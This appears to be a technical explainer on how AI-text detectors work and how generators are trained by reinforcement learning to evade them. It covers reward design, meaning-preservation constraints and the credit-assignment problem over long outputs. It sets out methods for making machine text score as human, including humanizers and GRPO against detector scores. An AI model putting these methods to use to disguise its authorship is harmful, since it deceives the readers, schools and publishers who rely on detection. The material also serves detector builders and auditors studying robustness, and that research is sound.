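# Training text generators against AI-text detectors with reinforcement learning, and the problem of credit assignment over long outputs

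## Text detectors, generators and what each side is trying to do

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a document. Universities, publishers and review sites use detectors to check essays, manuscripts and customer reviews. A generator, the language model that writes or rewrites the text, can also be trained on the detector's scores to produce text that scores as human. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) predicted a "cat and mouse game" between better detection and better generation.

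### One document, hundreds of choices

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word; 100 tokens come to about 70 English words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole document is therefore a product with one factor for each of its $L$ tokens:

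$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A text generator computes the probability of a 500-word admissions essay as a product of roughly 700 factors, one for each token. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would be $2^{700}$ possible essays, or about $10^{210}$.

The choices are also linked, because the probability of each token depends on every token before it. Opening an essay with "My grandmother kept bees" makes hives, honey and the past tense more likely for several hundred tokens than opening it with "Throughout history", so changing the first line can alter nearly everything after it.

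A detector's only input is the finished document. A tell is any feature of the text that raises the detector's score. Some tells are single words or punctuation habits, while others are patterns that span the whole text. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told Patrick McKenzie in the interview *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero* that the shapes of sentences and paragraphs are enough to distinguish Claude's text from ChatGPT's.

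### Two families of detector

One family of detectors applies a formula to the probability $p$ that a language model assigns to each token. These detectors rely on the fact that language models tend to assign high probability to text generated by language models. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average of $-\log p$ over the document's tokens, which is low when the text is predictable.

Perplexity alone is misleading when the prompt is unknown, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the prompt but very improbable without it, and the model they used for scoring gave it a higher perplexity than the average for human text. A simple perplexity threshold would therefore have misclassified it as human.

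Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related models, $M_1$ and $M_2$. It computes the log-perplexity of the actual text under $M_1$, then divides by the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's next-token predictions are under the other at the same positions:

$$B(s)=\frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

An odd subject raises both numbers, but their ratio stays low if the tokens are about as predictable as a model's own choices would have been in that context. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it machine-written.

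DetectGPT, from Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, uses small rewrites instead. In their main test a second model replaced about 15% of a passage's words, and did so 100 times over. The detector then compares the log probability of the original with the average for the rewritten versions $\tilde{x}$:

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(\tilde{x})]$$

A passage that the model produced tends to be near a local peak in the model's probability, so almost any edit makes it less likely. Human passages are not near such a peak, and editing them can raise their probability as well as lower it. The rewrites take a lot of computation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AdaDetectGPT* that a successor, Fast-DetectGPT, drops them and instead compares each token's log probability with the average expected at that position. Apart from a scaling factor, the score is the sum of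 these differences, with one term per token.

The other family consists of classifiers trained on text labelled as human or machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, to distinguish web pages from the output of GPT-2, OpenAI's generator at the time. The detector was about 95% accurate. OpenAI released it while acknowledging that access could help people evade detection.

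Commercial products follow the same plan with far more data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes pairing human documents with machine-written "mirrors" that match them in topic and length. If the human text is a five-star review of a diner, a language model writes another five-star review of that diner, so the classifier has to find a difference other than the subject. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that their rival product of the same name returns probabilities for three classes (human, AI and mixed) and a separate probability for each sentence.

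Both kinds of detector have known weaknesses. Statistical detectors need little or no labelled text, but they can flag famous human documents that language models have memorised, such as Emi and Spero's example of the Declaration of Independence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that trained classifiers overfit to the topics and generators in their training data. A detector's age also matters. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on six genres in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. An open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, while Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% in every genre.

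In watermarking, a model's developer uses a secret rule to bias the choice of tokens, and anyone who knows the rule can check a text for the bias. This works only if whoever controls the model cooperates, whereas the detectors described above take text from any source.

### Why the false positive rate matters more than the average

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On fake news articles generated by a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training.

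AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a university has to pick one. Its choice fixes the false positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. Out of 10,000 essays written by human students, the detector would flag 100 at a false positive rate of 1% and one at 0.01%. Raising the threshold reduces these false flags but lets more machine text through, and AUROC is a poor guide to how much more.

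A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no machine text at a low false positive rate. Suppose 1% of human texts, perhaps stiff cover letters, score above every machine text, and the other 99% score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch one machine text also flags all the cover letters, so the detector catches nothing at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Hans and colleagues found that, in practice, AUROC is often uncorrelated with detection rates when the false positive rate is below 1%. They therefore report the share of machine text caught at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is over 90% for Binoculars on ChatGPT's output.

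False positives are a bigger problem when people wrote most of the text, as is the case in most settings. Emi and Spero measured a false positive rate of 9.24% for one competing detector. Given 10,000 documents, 500 of them machine-written, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 878 and correctly flag at most 500.

Essays from before ChatGPT's release show how often detectors mistake human writing for AI text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2022. Each year, GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of essays "AI" with high confidence, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1% "AI". Each applicant submits several essays, so the share of applicants with at least one false flag was higher, averaging 0.8% for GPTZero and 0.3% for Pangram. Counting Pangram's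 "mixed" label as a flag too raised its share for 2022 applicants to 11.9%.

A small test cannot show that a detector's false positive rate is very low. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives from either product on 200 human texts, but a detector with a true rate of 1% would pass that test about 13% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 human texts with no errors. A rate measured on one kind of writing also does not carry over to another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an openly available Pangram model with its threshold set for 1% false positives on benchmark text. The rate was 4.5% on a control set of English web pages and 28.5% on bilingual pages. These figures are somewhat too high because any machine text in the control set counts as an error, but the flags clustered by website, which suggests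 that page templates were triggering the detector.

Published results also use different cut-offs for the false-positive rate. Adam and colleagues compare open detectors at 1%, citing the harm that false positives do to writers, and Jabarian and Imas propose a stringent cap of 0.5%. A generator that evades a detector at one of these rates may be caught at another.

### What a trainer can see of the detector

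Anyone who trains a generator against a detector needs some access to it, and the amount varies a great deal.

The most generous case is white-box access, in which the trainer holds the detector's internal weights. That is the position of anyone who downloads an open detector, and of a company attacking its own. With the weights a trainer can compute how strongly each token in a document affects the score. Adam and colleagues do this to GPTZero: they find the tokens that matter most and have another model substitute alternatives, subject to a limit on how much the perplexity may rise. (Papers on statistical detectors often use "white-box" for something else, namely a detector that can compute probabilities with the very model that wrote the text.)

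With black-box access, the trainer sees only the detector's outputs. A numeric score is still quite useful because it ranks two drafts even when the detector would flag both. A bare verdict is much less useful because if every draft comes back "AI", the trainer can't tell which was closest to passing. Products have differed in which outputs they provide, and those outputs have changed over time. Emi and Spero found in 2024 that GPTZero's exported results gave a category without the probabilities behind it, while Isley and colleagues later received a category plus a confidence level of low, medium or high.

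Some trainers have no access to the detector they want to evade, so they must train against a substitute and hope that the result carries over. Even for trainers who have access, an update to the detector can make what they learned from it outdated. GPTZero's *AI Detection* lists new "humanization" techniques among the reasons for its releases and criticizes academic papers for treating detectors as if they never changed.

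### Who trains against detectors

The most obvious group wants to hide machine authorship. It usually uses a humanizer, a program that rewrites a capable language model's text to remove the recognisable style. According to Spero, this is a separate step because users want a strong model for the content and need the second program only for the disguise. Spero's figures put Pangram's accuracy at over 99% on Claude's ordinary output and 90% to 95% on humanized text. Humanizers also vary in fluency, and *DAMAGE* (2025), a study of how to detect humanized text, sorts them into three tiers on that basis.

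Admissions data show the incentive. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written, although the programme forbade AI writing. The programme ran no detector, but its staff could often recognise machine prose themselves. After adjusting for hundreds of applicant characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimate that each such essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in 2023 and 2024.

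People who write their own prose can also end up adjusting it to pass a detector, as a generator does when it is trained against one. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged almost all of a short story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing; the writer says the work is entirely original. The article also quotes a journalist who runs every draft through Pangram before publication and has rewritten honest sentences so that it won't flag them.

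Researchers attack detectors to learn how much to trust them. Jabarian and Imas ran AI-generated text through a commercial humanizer and found that Pangram still caught most of it, while GPTZero and a third detector, OriginalityAI, were susceptible to the humanizer. They expect an arms race and recommend routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

Detector makers have a practical reason to study evasion, since they can train their detectors on the text that gets through. Dipper, a paraphrasing model, at first evaded GPTZero at a high rate. GPTZero now trains on Dipper's output, along with text from commercial humanizers and its own white-box attacks.

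Developers of language models may want less formulaic prose without wanting to hide that a model wrote it. Spero calls formulaic output mode collapse, meaning that a model keeps giving the most common reasonable answer, which works for code but makes prose dull. A detector's score is an easy way to measure how much text sounds like a chatbot, but it is imperfect because garbled text may also score as human. Training can therefore combine it with a measure of quality. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) samples several answers to each query and gives each one two scores: a detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote it, and a task-specific measure of quality. An adjustable weight sets how much each score counts in training.

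Whatever the motive for training against a detector, the generator usually receives one score for a text of several hundred tokens, with no indication of which tokens affected it. How does the generator learn what to change, and does the difficulty of learning this give the detector a lasting advantage?

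## How a detector's score becomes a training signal

A generator learns from a detector by trial and error. It writes several versions of a text, the detector scores each one, and the training software adjusts the generator to make it more likely to write the versions that scored as human. This method is called reinforcement learning. It trains a system on a numerical rating of what it did, called the reward, without showing it a correct answer.

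### One training cycle

David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, train a generator that rewrites machine text. Each cycle of their training has five steps:

1. The software picks a source text that a language model wrote, such as the abstract of a physics paper.
2. The generator writes several rewrites of it. They differ because the software draws every token at random from the generator's probabilities.
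3. A detector scores each rewrite.
4. The software turns each score into a reward, equal to 1 minus the detector's probability that a machine wrote the text. If there are several detectors, it averages their probabilities first.
5. A training algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the generator's weights.

The next cycle starts from another source text and a slightly different generator. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, use the same loop for a generator that writes from a prompt instead of rewriting a source text. The loop needs no human text. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, ran it on 10,000 machine-written texts, so anything their generator learned about human writing at this stage came through the scores.

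### Why backpropagation stops at the tokens

A neural-network detector is trained by a more direct method, backpropagation, which computes how a tiny change to each weight would change the final error. The software then adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. This works only if every step between the weights and the error is smooth.

Backpropagation can't be used to improve the detector's score through the generated text, because drawing a token is a discrete step. Suppose a generator gives "furthermore" a probability of 60% and "also" 40%, and the software draws "furthermore". A tiny change to the generator's weights might turn the 60% into 59.9%, but the text still contains "furthermore", so the detector's score does not change.

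*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem in generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a detector-like network train against each other. The method had worked well for images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can't be changed slightly. *SeqGAN* therefore treats the generator as a policy. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the reward comes from the opposing network once the text is complete.

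A trainer who has the detector's weights can get around the problem. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) feeds the detector a probability-weighted blend of all possible tokens instead of a sampled one, so the gradient can pass back to the generator.

Reinforcement learning works without the detector's weights because the average score changes smoothly with the generator's weights, even though a small change in those weights doesn't affect the score of any given text. Suppose the generator writes "furthermore" with probability 0.6 and "also" with probability 0.4, and the detector scores the two versions 0.2 and 0.6 for human-likeness. The average score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. Moving one percentage point of probability from "furthermore" to "also" raises it to 0.364. The generator can therefore improve by shifting probability towards texts that score well.

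### The policy gradient

Write $q$ for the prompt or source text, $y$ for an output with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, and $R(q,y)$ for its reward. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the generator with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ when given $q$. Training tries to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid q)\,R(q,y)$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, so the gradient of $J$ is the sum of $R(q,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$ over all outputs. No one can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible texts. But $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which turns the sum into an average over texts that the generator itself writes, and a handful of samples is enough to estimate an average. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over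 them. This gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\right],\qquad A_t=R(q,y)-b$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}$ is the average over sampled outputs, $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})$ is the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely at that point. $A_t$ is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline $b$. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The update uses only the reward's numerical value, so the detector can be a website that returns only a score.

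The baseline matters because detector scores are never negative. Without it, training would push up the probability of every sampled text, including those the detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities must sum to 1 and an equal push on every option therefore cancels out. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy, although much noise remains and grows with the length of the text.

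### PPO, GRPO and DPO

The main algorithms differ in where they get the baseline, or in whether they need one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a learned baseline. A second network, typically about as large as the generator, predicts the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, each token's advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction at that point. If the prediction is 0.7 after a lively opening, falls to 0.3 after a stock phrase, and the finished text scores 0.3, then the tokens sampled while the prediction was 0.7 have an advantage of −0.4 and the later ones have 0. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved beyond a set range in the direction indicated by the sign of its advantage, that token stops contributing to the gradient.

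PPO can thus give different tokens different advantages, but only as far as the second network's predictions are right. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that language-model training usually supplies a score only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a network that predicts accurately at every token. The paper introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which drops the second network and uses the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. Output $i$ has the advantage

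$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of outputs in the group and std is the standard deviation.

For example, four rewrites of the same paragraph might receive human-likeness scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80, which have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the detector returned only a verdict, with "human" for scores above 0.5.

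| Rewrite | Score | Advantage | Advantage from a bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +1.67 | +1.73 |

Every token of the fourth rewrite receives the same +1.67. If that rewrite opens with an odd, specific memory and ends with a paragraph beginning "In conclusion", the update makes both more likely in that context, even if the memory raised the score and the ending lowered it. Likewise, every token of the first rewrite receives −0.93, including any sentence that a person might well have written.

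The last column shows why David and Gervais prefer continuous scores: with bare verdicts, the difference between the first three rewrites disappears.

Lambert discusses a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08 would produce the same four advantages as the first group, although the detector classifies all four texts as machine-written with high confidence. This helps early in training against a strong detector, when nearly everything scores close to zero, but it can also magnify meaningless differences. David and Gervais omit the division, so in their version the second group's advantages would be a tenth the size of the first's.

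DPO, direct preference optimization, needs neither a baseline nor a reward in the usual sense. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, sampled two continuations of each prompt and labelled the one with the higher human-likeness score as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). They then trained the generator to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

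The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each text, the loss uses the ratio of the generator's probability to the frozen copy's, and it falls as this ratio grows for the preferred text compared with the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the generator moves from the frozen copy.

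DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a pair scoring 0.80 and 0.10 counts the same as a pair scoring 0.30 and 0.20. DPO doesn't solve the problem of shared credit either. The log probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so all the tokens of the preferred text again get the same weight.

Nicks and colleagues chose DPO after trying detector scores directly as rewards, which worked much worse. Later researchers, including David and Gervais, did train on the scores directly with GRPO, so the earlier failure probably had more to do with the algorithms than with the scores. GRPO keeps sampling from the current generator, whereas DPO in its usual form learns from pairs collected beforehand. Experiments in *DeepSeekMath* suggest that fresh samples matter. On two mathematics benchmarks, a method simpler than GRPO did about as well early in training with samples from the original model as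 with fresh ones, but later did clearly better with fresh samples. Nicks and colleagues got some of this benefit in one experiment by generating new pairs with the trained generator and running DPO again.

### What can go wrong when only the detector's score counts

A detector is trained on ordinary writing by people and machines, so its scores on other kinds of text can be arbitrary. A generator that samples widely enough will produce some unusual text that scores as human. Nicks and colleagues found such text when they trained a generator against GPTZero and only weakly constrained it to stay close to the original model. One output starts as a neuroscience abstract and turns into a sentence in which "British Army battalions at Singapore fell foul of Zener Cards". The detector's AUROC against this generator was 0.06, meaning it nearly always ranked the machine text as more human than real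 human text.

A rewrite can also be fluent but differ in meaning from the source. If the detector's input doesn't include the source, the generator isn't penalized for deleting a difficult detail or swapping two names.

Lack of variety is a problem that develops more slowly. Once one style scores well, GRPO makes it more common in the next group of outputs, and the score doesn't reward variety. The most evasive generator that Tommasel and Rodriguez trained wrote shorter, simpler texts with a narrower vocabulary than the model they started from did.

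### Keeping the generator close to the original model

The usual protection against gibberish is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(q,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)}\right]$$

The second term is a sum over tokens. If the generator now gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the original model gave it 0.4, drawing that token adds log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.2, to the sum. If the original model gave it 0.001, drawing the token adds about 6.2. Random strings of words contain many tokens to which the original model gave such low probabilities.

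The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid q)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)\,e^{R(q,y)/\beta}$$

It reweights the original model's texts according to their rewards. Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, the odds of any kind of text, gibberish included, can rise by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. With a moderate $\beta$, a text that the original model would almost never write stays rare however human it scores, and as $\beta$ approaches zero that protection disappears. (DPO's loss comes from rearranging the same formula so that the two policies stand in for the reward.)

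PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term. In both methods the penalty varies from token to token, but in GRPO the detector's score contributes the same amount to every token in an output.

A KL penalty pulls the generator back towards the original model's fluent prose, but also towards the habits the detector catches. Tommasel and Rodriguez found that with no penalty, their generator ended up repeating tokens when they trained all its weights. With the strongest penalties, it did not learn to evade the detector.

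### Keeping the meaning

A KL penalty does little for meaning, because a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Trainers therefore add a term that compares the output with its source. Ranganath and Ramesh use a network that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The reward becomes a weighted sum,

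$$R=r_{\mathrm{det}}+w\,r_{\mathrm{sem}}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the human-likeness score, $r_{\mathrm{sem}}$ is the similarity to the source and $w$ is a fixed weight.

Suppose the first three rewrites above have similarities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, and the fourth has only 0.60 because it dropped half the content. With $w=1$ their rewards are 1.05, 1.12, 1.20 and 1.40, so the fourth still has the highest reward. The third overtakes it only if $w$ is greater than about 1.67. In a weighted sum, a high enough detector score can always offset some loss of meaning, and $w$ determines how much.

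A hard floor on similarity removes that trade for each text. If any rewrite with a similarity below 0.85 earns nothing, the rewards become 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0, and the advantages become −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 and −1.34. The fourth rewrite goes from best to worst. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a similar rule outside detection, in which the similarity reward is zero up to a threshold and rises gradually above it. However, a floor gives zero to both a near miss and a complete failure, so if every output in a group falls below it, the rewards don't show the generator which came closest.

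### A weighted sum or a constraint

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the floor on the average instead. They maximise the detector reward, minus a KL penalty, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{sem}}]\ge\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest average similarity that the trainer will accept. The software computes one set of GRPO advantages from the detector's scores and another from the similarities, and combines them as $A_{\mathrm{det}}+\lambda A_{\mathrm{sem}}$. After each update it also adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$:

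$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda-\eta\,(\bar r_{\mathrm{sem}}-\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar r_{\mathrm{sem}}$ is the average similarity of the latest outputs and $\eta$ is a step size. If similarity drops below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and preserving meaning counts for more, while if similarity is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls and the detector's score counts for relatively more.

In principle, some fixed weight would strike the same balance as the final value of $\lambda$, but the trainer has no good way of knowing it in advance. Wang and colleagues tried three fixed weightings with a target similarity of 0.85, and all three missed it. Moving from the second weighting to the third cut the detector reward from 0.76 to 0.35 and raised similarity by only 0.003. The constrained version reached a similarity of 0.857 with a detector reward of 0.72. Deciding how much loss of meaning to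 tolerate is also easier than guessing how much detector score a unit of similarity should be worth.

The constraint applies only to the average, so a generator can satisfy a floor of 0.85 even if half its rewrites score 0.95 and the other half score 0.77.

The measure of similarity also matters. Wang and colleagues compared "Alicia gave Marcus the camera before the concert" with a version in which Marcus gives Alicia the camera. The swap lowered the similarity between whole-sentence embeddings only from 1 to 0.997. They therefore chose BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token and fell to 0.917. That is still well above the floor of 0.85, and the same swap in a long document would lower the score much less. BERTScore compares individual tokens, but their training uses only the overall score, so a reversed fact gets the same similarity advantage as every accurate sentence around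 it.

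## Why one score says little about which token gave the text away

GRPO gives every token in a high-scoring rewrite the same advantage, including the tokens that lowered its score. These errors cancel over many outputs, because a harmful token appears slightly more often in low-scoring texts than in high-scoring ones. The number of outputs needed depends on the length of the text, and even more on whether the features that give it away come from the generator's general habits or from separate decisions at different points in the text.

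### The credit assignment problem

In 1961, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described this difficulty as the credit assignment problem. A chess program makes a vast number of decisions during a game but receives only the result at the end. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, and concluded that this works only if the decisions are sufficiently independent. An early system that learned to write short computer programs showed what can happen when they aren't. It credited every instruction in a program that worked, and took about 1,000 times as long as random guessing would have. Minsky recommended rewarding partial successes and gradually increasing the difficulty of the training problems. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis addressed the case where the reward arrives long after the decision.

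The policy gradient does not identify which actions were responsible for the reward. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that good actions are still favored on average, but the estimate is much noisier than one that matches rewards to actions.

Credit itself has an exact definition, which Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language-model training, gives as a difference between two averages. Applied to a single token, it is

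$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}[R\mid y_{<t},\,y_t]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid y_{<t},\,y'_t]$$

The effect of the token $y_t$ that the generator wrote is the difference between two averages. The first is the average reward over many ways of finishing the text after $y_t$, and the second is the same average after an alternative token $y'_t$ in its place. The effect therefore depends on the alternative. For example, "furthermore" may make a text seem less human than "also" would, but more human than "it is important to note" would. The score of one finished text is a single noisy estimate of the first average and contains no information about the second.

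### A document with a separate decision at every token

A toy model shows how serious this problem is. Suppose a document has $T$ positions, and at each one the generator either uses a tell ($x_i=1$) or avoids it ($x_i=0$), with probability 1/2 each and independently of the other positions. The detector counts the tells, so the reward is $R=-\sum_i x_i$. Each position has its own adjustable parameter, the log-odds of using the tell there. Anyone who knew the rule would avoid the tell at every position, but the generator receives only the total.

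Write $y_i=x_i-\tfrac12$, which is $+\tfrac12$ for a tell and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. This is also the derivative of the text's log probability with respect to the parameter at position $i$. The average reward is $-T/2$, and with that as the baseline the advantage is $-\sum_j y_j$. One output then gives this estimate of the gradient at position $i$:

$$\hat g_i=-y_i\sum_{j=1}^{T}y_j=-\frac14-y_i\sum_{j\neq i}y_j$$

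The $-\tfrac14$ is the correct push away from the tell, and it is the same in every output. The other term depends on what happened at the other $T-1$ positions. It averages zero, but its variance is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac{T-1}{4}=\tfrac{T-1}{16}$. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the mean divided by the standard deviation, is therefore

$$\frac{1/4}{\sqrt{T-1}/4}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{T-1}}$$

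In a 100-token text, the noise is about ten times as large as the signal. A typical good output might contain 45 tells instead of the expected 50. Its advantage is positive, so the update makes every token choice in it more likely, including the 45 tells. An output with 55 tells has a negative advantage, so the update discourages its 45 good choices along with the tells.

Averaging over $N$ outputs multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt N$, so for outputs of $T$ tokens it takes about $T-1$ outputs to bring the ratio to 1. That is roughly 100 outputs for 100 tokens and 1,000 for 1,000 tokens. Even then, the estimate for any given position has the wrong sign about 16% of the time.

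Other ways of analysing the scores would also need many scored outputs. If each position affected the score by its own unknown amount, each total score would give one equation in $T$ unknowns, so recovering all the amounts would take about $T$ scores unless most of the amounts were zero.

Without the baseline, the variance would be $(T^2+T-1)/16$, and a 100-token text would take about 10,000 outputs instead of 100.

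PPO's second network could reduce the noise further. In the toy model, perfect predictions from this network would halve the average variance by removing the noise from all the earlier positions and leaving only the noise from later ones. But such networks are hard to train reliably, as Shan, Zhong and colleagues note in *Bringing Value Models Back*. A correct mark for every position would remove all the noise, so one output would be enough.

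Similar problems appear in real training. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies training on a learned model of human preferences, which also gives one score per response. The paper links that single score to noisy gradients and unstable updates in long responses. It argues that dividing the score among tokens does not necessarily help, because a noisy judgement of the whole response contains no reliable information about single tokens, and dividing it can amplify the noise.

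### One habit behind many tokens

A real generator uses the same weights at every position, so a tendency to write "furthermore" affects every sentence in which that word could appear.

The opposite extreme is a toy generator with one parameter that sets the probability of a tell at all $T$ positions. The derivative of the log probability is now $\sum_i y_i$, and the gradient estimate from one output is

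$$\hat g=-\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{T}y_i\Bigr)^2$$

Its mean is $-T/4$ and its variance is $T(T-1)/8$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{T/4}{\sqrt{T(T-1)/8}}=\sqrt{\frac{T}{2(T-1)}}$$

This ratio is about 0.71 for any text longer than a few dozen tokens. Using two outputs raises it to 1, whether the text is a paragraph or a book. The estimate also never has the wrong sign, because a square can't be negative. Outputs with more tells than average score below average and those with fewer score above it, so the update reduces the habit both when it discourages the first kind and when it imitates the second.

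Most habits lie between these extremes. If one parameter governs $k$ of the $T$ positions and the rest are independent, the signal is $k/4$. The habit itself contributes a variance of $k(k-1)/8$ and the other positions contribute $k(T-k)/16$, which gives a ratio of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{T+k-2}}$$

For a 500-word essay of 700 tokens, the cost falls quickly as the habit becomes more widespread:

| Positions governed by the habit | Outputs for a ratio of 1 |
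|---|---|
| 1 | 699 |
| 7 | 101 |
| 70 | 11 |
| 700 | 2 |

One score per document is enough for a generator to unlearn a word it overuses, a punctuation habit or an even sentence rhythm. Tommasel and Rodriguez's most evasive generator made changes of this kind, producing shorter, plainer texts.

Training can still detect a habit that appears only once per document, because the generator uses the same weights for every prompt. If nearly every essay ends with "In conclusion", nearly every output provides evidence about that phrase. A habit that appears in one essay out of a hundred, such as a stock description of a grandparent's hands, takes about a hundred times as many outputs to detect. For 700-token essays, that is about 70,000 outputs, or seven times the number of source texts in Ranganath and Ramesh's training set.

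Tells that depend on context are even harder to learn from one score. A short sentence may look human after a long one but machine-written after four other short ones. If the two situations are equally common and matter equally, training pushes the generator's general tendency towards short sentences in both directions, and the pushes cancel. The generator has to treat the two situations differently, and each such distinction leaves less evidence for each situation.

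An early choice about a document's plan is easy to credit if it affects many later tokens, because its effect on the score is large. If one opening leads to ten fewer tells than another, and the generator uses both equally often, it takes about $(T-1)/10^2$ outputs to bring the ratio to 1, or seven for a 700-token essay. But mode collapse makes equal use unlikely, and a generator that writes the same five-paragraph outline 99 times out of 100 provides few comparisons. In the toy model, raising the probability of the tell at one position from 50% to 99% increases the number of outputs needed there from about 700 to about 18,000.

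Following a new plan also requires more than one unusual token. A digressive essay needs an opening that wanders, a middle that follows up the digression and an ending that does not restate three balanced points. If the generator samples only the opening, the result may be an ordinary chatbot essay with an odd first paragraph, and may score no better than before.

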